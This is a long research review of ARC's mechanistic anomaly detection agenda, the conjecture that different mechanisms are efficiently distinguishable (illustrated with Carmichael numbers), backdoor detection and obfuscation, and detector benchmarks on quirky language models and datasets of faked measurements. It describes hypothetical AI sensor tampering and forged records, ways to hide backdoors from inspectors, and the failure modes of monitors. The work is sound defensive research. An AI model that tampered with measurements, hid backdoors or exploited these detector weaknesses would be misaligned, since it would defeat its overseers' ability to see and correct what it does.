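Every fix so far assumes that the predictor's computation differs depending on whether the diamond is guarded or the picture is faked, and that some procedure can detect this difference in a reasonable time. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano considered whether the second assumption might be false.

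Christiano's conjecture is that whenever a computation can produce the same output through two clearly different mechanisms, there is an efficient procedure, called a discriminator, that can tell which mechanism was responsible on any input. For the toy network, the discriminator only has to check whether unit A or unit B is on. ARC's "plan A" was to rely on the conjecture for all models. Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

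The general conjecture could fail for some peculiar mathematical function while every form of sensor tampering remained detectable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the name "tractability of discrimination" for the narrower claim that matters most, which is that people can efficiently find a discriminator between actions that keep humans safe and actions that only make them look safe. (A related conjecture, "tractability of explanation", concerns how hard it is to find explanations.) If the general conjecture turned out to be false, ARC would look for some special feature of tampering to use instead.

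### A test that primes and a few impostors pass

Christiano's best hard case comes from number theory. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, but looking for divisors of a number with hundreds of digits takes far too long. The Fermat test checks a number n without looking for any:

1. Pick a random whole number a that is smaller than n.
2. Raise a to the power n, divide by n and keep the remainder.
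3. If the remainder is a, then n passes.

For example, 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, so 9 fails.

Primes always pass. Most other numbers that pass by luck will fail if you try a second value of a. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which aren't prime but pass for every a. Below one billion there are about 51 million primes and only 646 Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

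*Primality Tests*, an online introduction to the subject, explains why 561 passes. By a theorem of Fermat's, if p is prime and a isn't a multiple of p, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by p. So a² leaves 1 on division by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 on division by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 on division by 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases. Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore also by 561. (If a is a multiple of one of the three primes, both remainders for that prime are zero.)

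In general, a number n passes for every a if no prime divides n more than once and, for each prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1. Christiano's post gives only the second condition, which isn't enough. For example, 9 = 3 × 3 meets that condition, since 2 divides 8, but fails the test.

A prime meets both conditions because its only prime factor is itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. A Carmichael number meets them through a coincidence among several factors. In Christiano's description, the test is meant to detect factors, but here their effects happen to cancel out. The test therefore gives the same output for primes and Carmichael numbers through two clearly different mechanisms.

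### From numbers to sensors

Suppose some people have never heard of primes, but notice that certain numbers keep passing the Fermat test and invent the concept "prime" to explain this. They ask an AI for a number that passes the test and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number.

An extreme case is a search for a number above 3 that passes the test for every a and whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Any such number is divisible by 3, so it isn't prime. If the search goes through the numbers in order, the first one it accepts is 561.

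Christiano's version of the analogy is about cameras that show smiling human faces. For the vault, it looks like this:

| Numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is safe |
| It is a Carmichael number | Somebody has tampered with the sensors |
| Randomly chosen numbers, almost none of them Carmichael numbers | The trusted data |
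| An extra property that few primes have | A robber whom few honest plans can stop |

The worry is that a predictor's forecast of the picture might work like the Fermat test. It would correctly forecast a picture of a diamond both when the diamond is safe and when it only appears to be, but nothing in its calculation would distinguish the two cases. In a sense, the predictor would have no knowledge of whether the diamond is safe, so it couldn't give the answer even if it were honest.

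Christiano finds this situation extremely weird, and admits that one could say it isn't a failure of ELK, since there is no knowledge to elicit. He advises against saying so while "knowledge" has no clear definition, because people could then excuse any inconvenient failure in the same way. However they classified the failure, they would still have built an AI that competently takes control away from humans.

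### How a stronger test catches 561

The Miller–Rabin test is a small extension of the Fermat test. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The test checks for any other such remainder, which would show that n is not prime.

To test 561, write 560 as 16 × 35. Then choose a base, say 2, calculate the remainder of 2³⁵, and square it four times:

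| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

The Fermat test uses only the last line, which is the same as it would be for a prime. But the third and fourth lines show that 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime. The same calculation can be used to factor 561. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, you can take the greatest common divisors of 561 with 66 and 68, which are 33 and 17.

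Any composite number, including a Carmichael number, has at most a one in four chance of passing a round of Miller–Rabin with a random base, and less than a one in a million chance of passing ten rounds. Primes and Carmichael numbers are therefore easy to tell apart, so they are not a counterexample to the claim that distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. Christiano wrote that he didn't have a single example of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient discriminator.

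The Fermat test is still an uncomfortable example, because people had it long before the 1970s, when they first found a fast test without its exceptions. Training could get stuck at the same point. It might find a predictor that works like the Fermat test, while nobody has a way to learn the stronger test that would show when the predictor's picture is false. The stronger test is also more complicated, so it might be harder to learn than the predictor.

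ARC would like a mechanical way to get from the weak test to the strong one. Ideally it would be a short instruction, such as "randomise these parts of the calculation", that takes fewer parameters to write down than the original test. Nobody has found one for primes. Christiano thought the most promising route was through another strong test, a randomised version of AKS. It replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a symbol that stands for no particular number. If n is prime, then

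(a + X)ⁿ = a + Xⁿ

once you reduce every coefficient to its remainder on division by n. For n = 3 and a = 1, the left side is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the two middle terms disappear because 3 leaves no remainder. For n = 561, the X³ term has a remainder of 187 and doesn't disappear. Large numbers would have far too many terms to write out, so the test also treats Xʳ as 1 for some small r, which keeps the expression short.

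Changing a to a + X looks like the kind of small edit ARC wants, but to find it, an automatic method would in effect have to discover something about prime numbers that people didn't discover until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. Christiano called this "a tall order". He chose the example because it seemed the most hopeless, and said that solving it would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

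### A friendlier example, and how much the examples prove

Christiano has also considered determinants. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It can be zero because both products contain a zero, as with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), or because two non-zero products cancel, as with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), where 12 − 12 = 0.

You can find out which has happened by replacing every non-zero entry with a new random number and calculating again. The first grid will give zero every time, while the second almost never will. This also works on large grids, which have too many products to list. The discriminator here is just "randomise these parts", and you can apply it without any insight into the particular grid.

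The determinant is good evidence that such shortcuts sometimes exist, but not that they always do, and I think Christiano was right to put the odds of that well below even. The conjecture is about every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory, physical systems and neural networks, and claims that broad are usually false. The lack of counterexamples would be stronger evidence for the conjecture if many people had looked for them, but it's hard to look without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Kumar's worry about unfalsifiability applies here too.

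In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gave odds on a different bet, about how hard it is to find explanations, so those odds don't update the 20% figure.

### Whether a discriminator exists, and whether anyone can find it

In a comment on Christiano's post, Benton pointed out that it mixes the question of whether an efficient discriminator exists for a given model with the question of whether there is an efficient way to produce that discriminator from the model. Protecting a vault requires both. Miller–Rabin is an efficient discriminator for the Fermat test, but its existence leaves the second question open.

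Christiano replied that the second claim can't be literally true because of obfuscated circuits, scrambled programs that could also make explanations hard to find. If somebody scrambles the toy network with a secret key, a discriminator exists, since you can use the key to unscramble the network and see which unit is on. But finding that discriminator from the scrambled network alone may be infeasible.

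Christiano therefore weakened the claim to let the procedure use some extra information, or advice, as long as the advice is no harder to learn than the model was. He argued that the secret key qualifies because it is built into the scrambled network, so if gradient descent can find the network, it can also find the key. He still gave priority to Benton's first question, because no advice will help if some mechanisms have no discriminator at all. He thought that if such cases exist, it should be possible to find an example.

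This supports ARC's plan to watch models during training, as does its work on backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can recognise the input that triggers a backdoor if the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger and the backdoor changes the model's output rarely enough. It also proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that a defender with realistic computing power does barely better than guessing.

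The hidden backdoor depends on a secret key, and a defender with that key could easily detect the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that a record of a neural network's training might serve the same purpose as the key. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. But trained networks are already hard to understand, so ARC considers less precise obfuscation much more plausible.

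Keenan and colleagues instead give their defender the finished weights and some trusted examples, and no information about how the model was trained. This suits a company that has downloaded someone else's model, but it also means that the worst-case result applies to the detector in principle, however well it does on the backdoors researchers have built so far.

It is unclear what a useful record of training would contain. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are therefore enough, in principle, to recreate all its weights. That is a very short description of a very large network, but running it means repeating the training. The overview suggests that the record might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run. It describes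 this part of the agenda as half-baked.

Structure can be hidden without cryptography. Thomas Read found a formula that conceals a backdoor from anyone who inspects it piece by piece, and Christiano and colleagues include it in their paper on backdoors. The formula is like a lock with 21 switches that should open when switches 20 and 21 are both on. An attacker wants the lock to open in one more case, when switches 1 to 20 are all on and switch 21 is off. The obvious way is to add a part that checks whether the first 20 switches are all on. With random settings, they are all on about once in a million tries, so a detector monitoring that part would flag it when it became active.

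Read's formula never checks this in one place. It mixes the last switch into every step. For a lock with only four switches, it is:

((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

Two letters side by side mean that both switches are on. Multiplying out the formula gives "x₁x₂x₃ or x₄x₃", which is the honest rule plus the backdoor. But however many switches there are, every gate in the formula receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so each gate's inputs are ordinary even on the attacker's special setting.

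This isn't a counterexample to the conjecture either, because rewriting the formula makes the suspicious part visible again. But it does rule out simple discriminators that check each part of a model separately for unusual activity. A detector may first have to find the right way to rewrite the model, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

### What else would fail

If some forms of tampering have no discriminator, the problem extends well beyond mechanistic anomaly detection. The original ELK problem was that training might produce a human simulator instead of the direct translator, but in these cases there would be no direct translator to find. Even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations, training couldn't produce a reporter that determines whether the diamond is safe, because no network of a practical size could compute the answer.

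Interpretability would have the same limitation. Researchers might understand the predictor as thoroughly as mathematicians understand the Fermat test and still have no quick way to decide whether a particular plan achieves its goal or only appears to.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. But if the best way to plan uses a predictor, and nobody can tell whether the outcomes it predicts involve tampering, the debaters can't tell either. People might then get a weaker system that avoids such predictors, which is safer than one that tampers. Christiano warns that this could still end in catastrophe if the safe systems are much weaker than the unsafe ones and developers don't coordinate.

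He concludes that any approach meant to work for arbitrarily powerful AI would have to rely on more than the fact that tampering is a different mechanism. Even so, he thinks people might manage for a long time, possibly with AI well beyond human ability. This argument shows how much depends on the conjecture, but it is not evidence for or against it.

### Is the AI just not good enough?

One reader objected that these cases show a lack of capability. An AI can't be expected to learn about Carmichael numbers if none appear in its training data. Likewise, if somebody can corrupt cameras through "etheric interference", a force unknown to both people and the AI, the AI will miss it. The reader's fix is to catch a case, add it to the training data and train again. The reader also argued that an AI could hardly tamper on purpose by a method it doesn't know about.

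Christiano replied that he isn't worried about etheric interference. A predictor that doesn't model it won't forecast a good picture from a plan that uses it, so a search for good pictures won't select such a plan. The Fermat case is different because the AI only has to run the test to predict that 561 will look prime. It can therefore search through plans until it predicts a good picture from one, then carry out that plan, without any part of the system determining whether the plan is honest.

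This answers the original objection, but the reader then raised a better one, that it's hard to see how a realistic predictor could be like this. A simulation of the vault would represent the events that lead to the picture, and good enough tools should be able to find the theft among them. For the theft to stay hidden, the predictor would have to be a messy set of special-purpose rules that predict the picture without representing what happened to the diamond. Christiano agreed that such a model sounded bizarre and thought it should be possible to settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

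Another reader asked why people should be able to tell the mechanisms apart if an AI can't, and whether people who can't are asking for anything coherent. Prime numbers show that they could be. The definition of a prime was clear long before anyone had a fast way to check whether a number was prime, and anyone patient enough could check slowly. Whether the diamond is in the vault could be just as definite, and just as slow to establish from the predictor's calculations.

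### Coping without a discriminator

One of three fallbacks Christiano describes is to make the sensors so hard to fool that guarding the diamond is always easier. People could install many different sensors, attack them to find their weaknesses, and get help from other AI systems. He points out that today it would be almost absurd for a human rebellion to succeed without leaving a trace. The sensors also don't have to prove that tampering took place, as long as people can tell when it might explain a set of records and reject those records.

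A reader suggested using cryptography. The owner could put a tag inside the diamond that holds a secret code and answers a stream of challenges from a laser. A high-speed camera would record the answers. To fake the picture, a thief would have to extract the secret in the time between two frames, or keep the tag answering from somewhere else. This would make the vault much harder to rob, but the reader wasn't sure the idea could be extended to anything much closer to the real problem. It is much less clear what the tag would be if the aim were to keep people safe and free.

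ARC has two deeper worries about hardened sensors. First, if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up stored in a data centre, an AI that took over the data centre could rewrite all the evidence at once. Second, people would be living in a world where the most capable AI systems are in effect looking for ways to fool them, and only the balance of physical power keeps those systems from succeeding. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could tip that balance. I would still trust this fallback more than the other two for the near future, because people can start on it now and test each sensor by trying to fool it.

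Another fallback only requires sensors good enough that nobody can fool them by accident, so that any successful tampering comes from a system that is trying to tamper. The part of the AI that proposes plans might be able to distinguish honest plans from dishonest ones even if the predictor can't.

Carmichael numbers show why this is attractive. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. With k = 1, that gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A program that uses this recipe computes the factors, so anyone who inspects its working can see that the result isn't prime. The working of a program that tries random numbers wouldn't contain the factors, but such a program would almost never find a Carmichael number, because only about one in 50 trillion numbers up to 10²¹ is a Carmichael number.

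If honest success is rare enough, a search can find plans that tamper without being designed to look for them. When a number's digits have to add up to a multiple of 3, no prime above 3 qualifies, and a program that uses no information about factors will still find 561. Christiano considers this step the main obstacle, because a planner might find successful plans without distinguishing between the mechanisms, just as the predictor does. He adds that the primality example doesn't translate easily into this setting, which suggests that the planner's problem might be different.

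An AI could seemingly always tamper without much thought by simply building another AI to do it. Christiano doesn't think this defeats the idea, because the new AI would itself have to tamper deliberately, so a procedure for recognising the tampering would exist somewhere inside it. This is somewhat reassuring, provided the owner can inspect the new AI's workings.

The remaining fallback is to assume that a dangerous AI knows what it is doing. Researchers would need a definition of "knowledge" under which such an AI knows it is disempowering people, a method that detects any tampering the AI knows about, and a way to check that the AI understands its situation well enough for the method to apply. Christiano suggests that whether a number is prime is close to a raw fact, with little internal structure to understand, whereas an AI that plans a theft would probably have a working model of cameras,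 robbers and diamonds. If researchers could show that having such a model rules out cases like the Fermat test, they could monitor whether real systems have one.

This fits the intuition that nobody can carry out an elaborate fraud without knowing it, but it is the least developed of the three. It needs a definition of knowledge, which ARC has worked without since 2021. Christiano also suggests tracking how hard it is for an AI to answer honest questions about the world, and treating growing difficulty as a warning. That could be tried sooner, but people can only measure the difficulty where they can check the answers, and ARC worries most about cases where they can't.

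## Detectors built on activations and their results on "quirky" language models

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC's test requires, so researchers who want a working detector now use a statistical description of the model's internal activity on trusted data. This approach rests on the hypothesis, stated by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, that abnormal behaviour comes with statistically unusual activity inside the network. They tested it at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and found that it held on some tasks but not others.

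### From activations to a flag

Most of these detectors work in four steps:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and record some numbers, called features, about how it processes each one.
2. Fit a description to those features, such as their averages and how they vary together.
3. Run the model on a new input, record the same features, and score how badly they fit the description.
4. Flag the input if its score is above a cutoff.

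The simplest features are the activations themselves. A language model has many layers, so researchers often score each layer separately and then combine the scores. But activations reflect all the information the model has extracted from an input, including details that don't affect its answer, like the new kind of drill in the toy network.

Attribution patching is meant to ignore unusual activity that doesn't affect the output. It estimates how much the output would change if researchers replaced part of the network's activity with its usual value. The estimate is the change in that part's value multiplied by how steeply the output responds to it. In the toy network, the drill unit D is 16 instead of its usual 10, but the output doesn't respond to D, so its estimated effect is (10 − 16) × 0 = 0. The "screen" unit B is 1 instead of its usual 0, and the output rises one for one with B, so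 its estimated effect is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. This stands out because B's effect is zero on every trusted input. EleutherAI estimated the effect of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, on the model's preference for "yes" over "no".

A third kind of feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Researchers hope each number stands for a single concept, so that a new mechanism would show up as a concept that was never active before.

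### Scoring rules and what they assume

Here are the main rules that Johnston and colleagues tried:

| Rule | What raises an input's score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Being far from the trusted average, allowing for how the features normally vary | Normal inputs form a single cloud |
| Local outlier factor | Having neighbours much further away than those neighbours' own neighbours | Normal inputs are close to other normal inputs, perhaps in several clusters |
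| New-feature count | Activating sparse features that no trusted input activated | A new mechanism uses new features |
| Likelihood ratio | Fitting a bell curve for the new inputs better than one for the trusted inputs | Anomalies are common enough to affect the first curve |
| Quantum entropy | Being far out in directions where the new inputs vary more than the trusted ones | Anomalies differ from trusted data in similar ways |

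Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor can give different results for the same input. Suppose a unit's activation is about −10 on half of the trusted inputs and about +10 on the other half. The average is 0, so a new input with an activation of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though no trusted input has an activation near 0. Its local outlier factor would be high, because the nearest trusted inputs are far from it but close to one another.

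The last two rules in the table need a batch of new inputs, but the anomalous ones don't have to be labeled. EleutherAI calls this the offline setting. In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted data and scores each new input as it arrives. Quantum entropy first rescales the features so that the trusted data varies equally in every direction. If the new batch then varies, for example, five times as much in one direction, it probably contains inputs that the model processes differently, and the rule gives that direction extra weight.

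Offline detection could help a company that collects suspicious cases and gradually improves its detector. The owner of the vault needs online detection, because the diamond would be gone before there was a batch of thefts to compare. Offline detection also has less advantage if every anomaly is of a different kind.

### What an AUROC leaves out

Most of the results below are AUROCs. Suppose a detector scores three normal inputs 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous inputs 3 and 5. The anomalous input has the higher score in five of the six possible anomalous-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A cutoff of 2.5 would catch both anomalies but raise one false alarm, while a cutoff of 4.5 would raise no false alarms but miss one anomaly.

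A high AUROC can make a detector seem more useful than it would be in practice, because it doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose the vault's detector has an AUROC of 95%, and its scores for harmless plans and tampering plans follow bell curves of equal width. To catch nine of the ten tampering plans among the 10,000 plans each day, the owner would need a cutoff that also flags about 15% of the harmless plans, or nearly 1,500.

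AUROC also doesn't show whether anyone could find the right cutoff. Keenan and colleagues suggest a cutoff that flags a fixed share of the trusted inputs, such as 5%. This works if harmless new inputs score like trusted ones. But suppose trusted inputs score about 1, while new inputs score about 5 if they are hard but normal and about 9 if they are anomalous. The detector has a perfect AUROC on the new inputs, yet a cutoff based on the trusted data would flag all of them, including the normal ones.

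### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need a model that sometimes uses a different mechanism, and they need to know when it does. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made "quirky" models by fine-tuning existing ones, or training them further. These models answer questions correctly unless the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and then they follow a faulty rule. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the answer, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

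The first version of the paper covered only arithmetic. The collection later grew to 12 datasets, including questions about city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, whether a review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. In many of these, Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a detector can't rely on the answer being wrong and has to use information about how the model produced it.

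Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only on easy questions with Alice's name in the prompt. They trained probes to predict the model's answer from each layer's activations, used the probes' predictions as features, and looked for outliers among harder questions with either Alice's or Bob's name. The AUROC was above 99% on arithmetic alone. The latest version of the paper, from 2024, reports 95% across the wider collection of datasets. According to EleutherAI, it was close to 99% on the datasets where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

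These results were encouraging, but every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones, and the fine-tuned model had to learn which names belonged to which group. The detector's trusted data used four Alice-like names, no Bob-like names, and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used the other 12 Alice-like names, 12 of the Bob-like names, and the hardest quarter of the questions.

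EleutherAI first tried its detectors on Mistral 7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters. It left out two datasets where the model hadn't learned the faulty rule well enough. The best online detector used the Mahalanobis distance of activations and averaged 87%, while the best offline detector used quantum entropy and averaged 94%. Detection later became harder on several datasets.

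### The second model

EleutherAI held out a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, while developing these methods. It was a fairer test because nobody had chosen the detectors for how well they worked on it. The table gives the AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for one online rule, the local outlier factor, and one offline rule, quantum entropy. Both use activations and combine scores across layers.

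| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 99.3% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Squaring | Not given | Not given | 91.5% | 100% |
| Population | 98.7% | 100% | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Hemisphere | 84.6% | 100% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
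| Sentiment | 65.8% | 97.5% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 51.3% | 81.4% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Science questions | 61.9% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 38.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 93.6% | 76.2% | 79.1% |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic with both models. On the other tasks it varied widely with Mistral and was poor with Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

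The averages somewhat understate the results for Llama. On the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently in the way the test requires, so there was little or no abnormal behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but Llama's averages in the table include all three tasks. Without them, its averages would be about 84% online and 90% offline.

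The detectors' poor results on population and sentiment are harder to excuse, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on both. No online detector got above 58.1% on population when combining scores across layers. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it. I think two tasks are enough to support this, since it only takes one undetected kind of tampering to lose the diamond.

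The right answer was "yes" for all of the easy normal population questions but for none of the hard ones, so a detector that has only seen the model answer "yes" correctly may treat a correct "no" as strange. The science questions had almost the same imbalance, which may be why the offline detector scored 38.6% on them with Llama, worse than guessing. But the imbalance can't fully explain the population result, because the same detectors scored at least 98.7% on population with Mistral.

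### Why the detectors failed together

The best predictor of a detector's success was how far apart the model's activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral.

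This helps explain past results, but no one could have used it to predict them, because measuring the separation requires examples of Bob. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that didn't require those examples. The variance of the model's outputs was only weakly related to the separation, accounting for about 21% of the differences.

Applying more detection rules to the same activations didn't help much. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier detector and 0.99 with those of the detector that counts new sparse features. EleutherAI also tried measuring Mahalanobis distance after a normalising flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution, but the scores were almost identical to those from the raw activations. If the two mechanisms barely differ in the activations, a more elaborate description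 of the same activations is unlikely to separate them.

Attributions gave a more independent signal. The Mahalanobis detector on activations had a correlation of 0.60 with the local outlier factor detector on attributions. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, switching from activations to attributions raised the local outlier factor's AUROC with Mistral from 51.3% to 95.7%. On sentiment with Llama, a variant that measured effects on a probe had an AUROC of 74.1%, compared with 48.8% for activations.

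This is some evidence for ARC's idea of looking at what affects the output, but the advantage didn't carry over to most tasks. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Combining the two didn't fix this. On the sentence task, Mahalanobis distance fell from 90.8% with attributions alone to 46.8% when EleutherAI added activations to the same feature list. Averaging the two detectors' scores instead avoided that drop, but didn't improve the overall results.

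The detectors may also have measured the wrong parts of the network. Separately, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character's name and swapped activations between them. On several datasets, a connection between two of the last processing blocks seemed to play a large role in switching from Alice's answers to Bob's. The attribution detectors measured the effects of attention heads, but this connection doesn't pass through one. EleutherAI could find the connection only by using examples of Bob, which wouldn't be available to a real detector. After the Llama results, the group decided to lower the method's priority unless someone came up with a substantially new approach.

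### What the Bob cue tests

The quirky models reproduce several parts of ARC's problem well. The detector gets no labelled anomalies, the questions become harder after training, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used. Researchers also know the truth about every example, so they can measure how often a detector is wrong.

However, a detector can succeed by recognising the cue instead of the faulty rule. Results on modular addition suggest that this happens even with the larger set of names. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks where Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour, but their detectors still separated the two groups almost perfectly. The detectors were probably responding to the model's representation of which group a name belonged to. Mistral may also have begun to apply Bob's rule without this affecting its answers, but the test can't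 distinguish these explanations.

With Mistral, quantum entropy averaged 92.6% on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 96.4% on questions where they wouldn't. A mechanistic detector should catch Bob in both cases, since his method is faulty even when he gets the right answer. But a detector that only recognized Bob-like names would also do well in both, so the comparison doesn't show whether quantum entropy detects the faulty method or the names.

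These datasets also don't test whether a detector wrongly flags mechanisms that are new but harmless. Only Bob's answers come from new mechanisms, so a detector isn't penalized for flagging every mechanism that is unfamiliar. One test would be to add a third character, Carol, who always answers correctly but uses a method that Alice never uses. An ideal detector would flag Bob but not Carol, while detectors like those in the table might well flag both.

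Bob's rule is also much easier to study than a rare act of tampering. Fine-tuning gave the model many examples of the rule, and a single name triggers it, whereas a deceptive model might respond to a subtle combination of circumstances. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that detectors might do no better than guessing on real ones. They think the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

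### Newer detectors

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a score like the Mahalanobis distance to how activations change from one layer to the next. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores groups of prompts rather than single inputs. In one test, it divided a pool of prompts into 518 groups of ten and looked for the group that triggered a hidden obsession with Harry Potter. Across eight models with backdoors, the group containing the trigger ranked well above a random baseline. This method could help people inspect a model before they use it, but only if their pool includes prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour.

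Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) got better results from sparse features than EleutherAI did in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. For some of their models, the autoencoder turns about 4,000 activations into about 16,000 features, of which only 100 or so are active at once. Similar inputs tend to activate the same features. The paper's simpler detector therefore sorts safe inputs into clusters, keeps only the features that are active most often, and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre.

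They tested two versions on six models, fitting the detectors only to safe inputs. At least one version beat Mahalanobis distance on every model, but usually by less than four percentage points. The biggest improvement was on GPT-oss 20B, from 84.3% to 91.9%. A probe trained with labelled examples of unsafe inputs scored between 97.2% and 99.3% on the six models, so detectors without such examples still perform much worse. The tests also involve detecting unsafe inputs, such as harmful requests, which may differ from safe ones in subject matter, rather than distinguishing between two mechanisms that produce the same answer to the same question.

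The detector from Keenan and colleagues, which compares how inputs respond to small changes in a model's weights, more plausibly does this. They tried an offline version on the quirky addition task, with only Alice's examples as trusted data, and got an AUROC of 100%. The inputs grouped both by the model's answer and by which character was speaking. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and activation detectors already worked on the addition task, so the result doesn't show that the new method would succeed on tasks where they failed.

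The method is also slow. On one high-end chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for a model with two billion parameters and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector to pick out suspicious inputs and their own method to check them. That would save little time on a task like population with Llama, since a detector that did no better than guessing would have to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of the anomalies.

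## Tests on tampered measurements, backdoors and toy worlds

A good test of a detector needs a behaviour that a model can produce through two mechanisms, trusted data in which only one of them occurs, and a record of which mechanism produced the behaviour in each test case. The quirky models nearly meet these requirements, except that the names in their prompts reveal which mechanism is at work. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* adds that tests vary in how much their harmless new inputs differ from the trusted data.

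### Four datasets of faked measurements

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built datasets in which the harmless inputs are unfamiliar too. Each example has a text, at least three yes-or-no measurements, and a hidden ground-truth label that the measurements should track. Real and fake positives both have all measurements positive, but the label is positive only for the real ones. A detector has to distinguish the fake positives in the untrusted set from real positives that are harder than anything in the trusted set.

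Three of the datasets are the vault code, the stories about an AI with a profit target, and the computer programs. In the fourth, the model reads a text and a list of editing instructions of the form "if the text has this property, make this change". The last instruction is to add expressions of joy, some confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film if the text meets its condition. The hidden fact is whether the text meets that condition, and the measurements check whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Other instructions on the list can produce all three without the last one.

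| Dataset | Example of a fake positive | Real positives in untrusted training data | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault code | A robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the printed contents | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Stories | An AI forges the bank's website and the transaction records | About 600 | About 500 |
| Text editing | Other instructions add hopeful anticipation, prediction markets and an action film | About 1,100 | About 100 |
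| Programs | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | About 41,000 | About 5,100 |

Both the measurements and the hidden facts came from GPT-4's answers to questions about each story, so the ground truth is only as accurate as those answers.

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, as a counterpart to the vault's predictor. They then tried to turn this model into a detector without using the hidden facts for the untrusted examples. Their AUROC compares only real positives with fake ones. In the vault test, they left out cases where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. The scores therefore don't show how a detector would treat an AI that guards the diamond and also interferes with a sensor.

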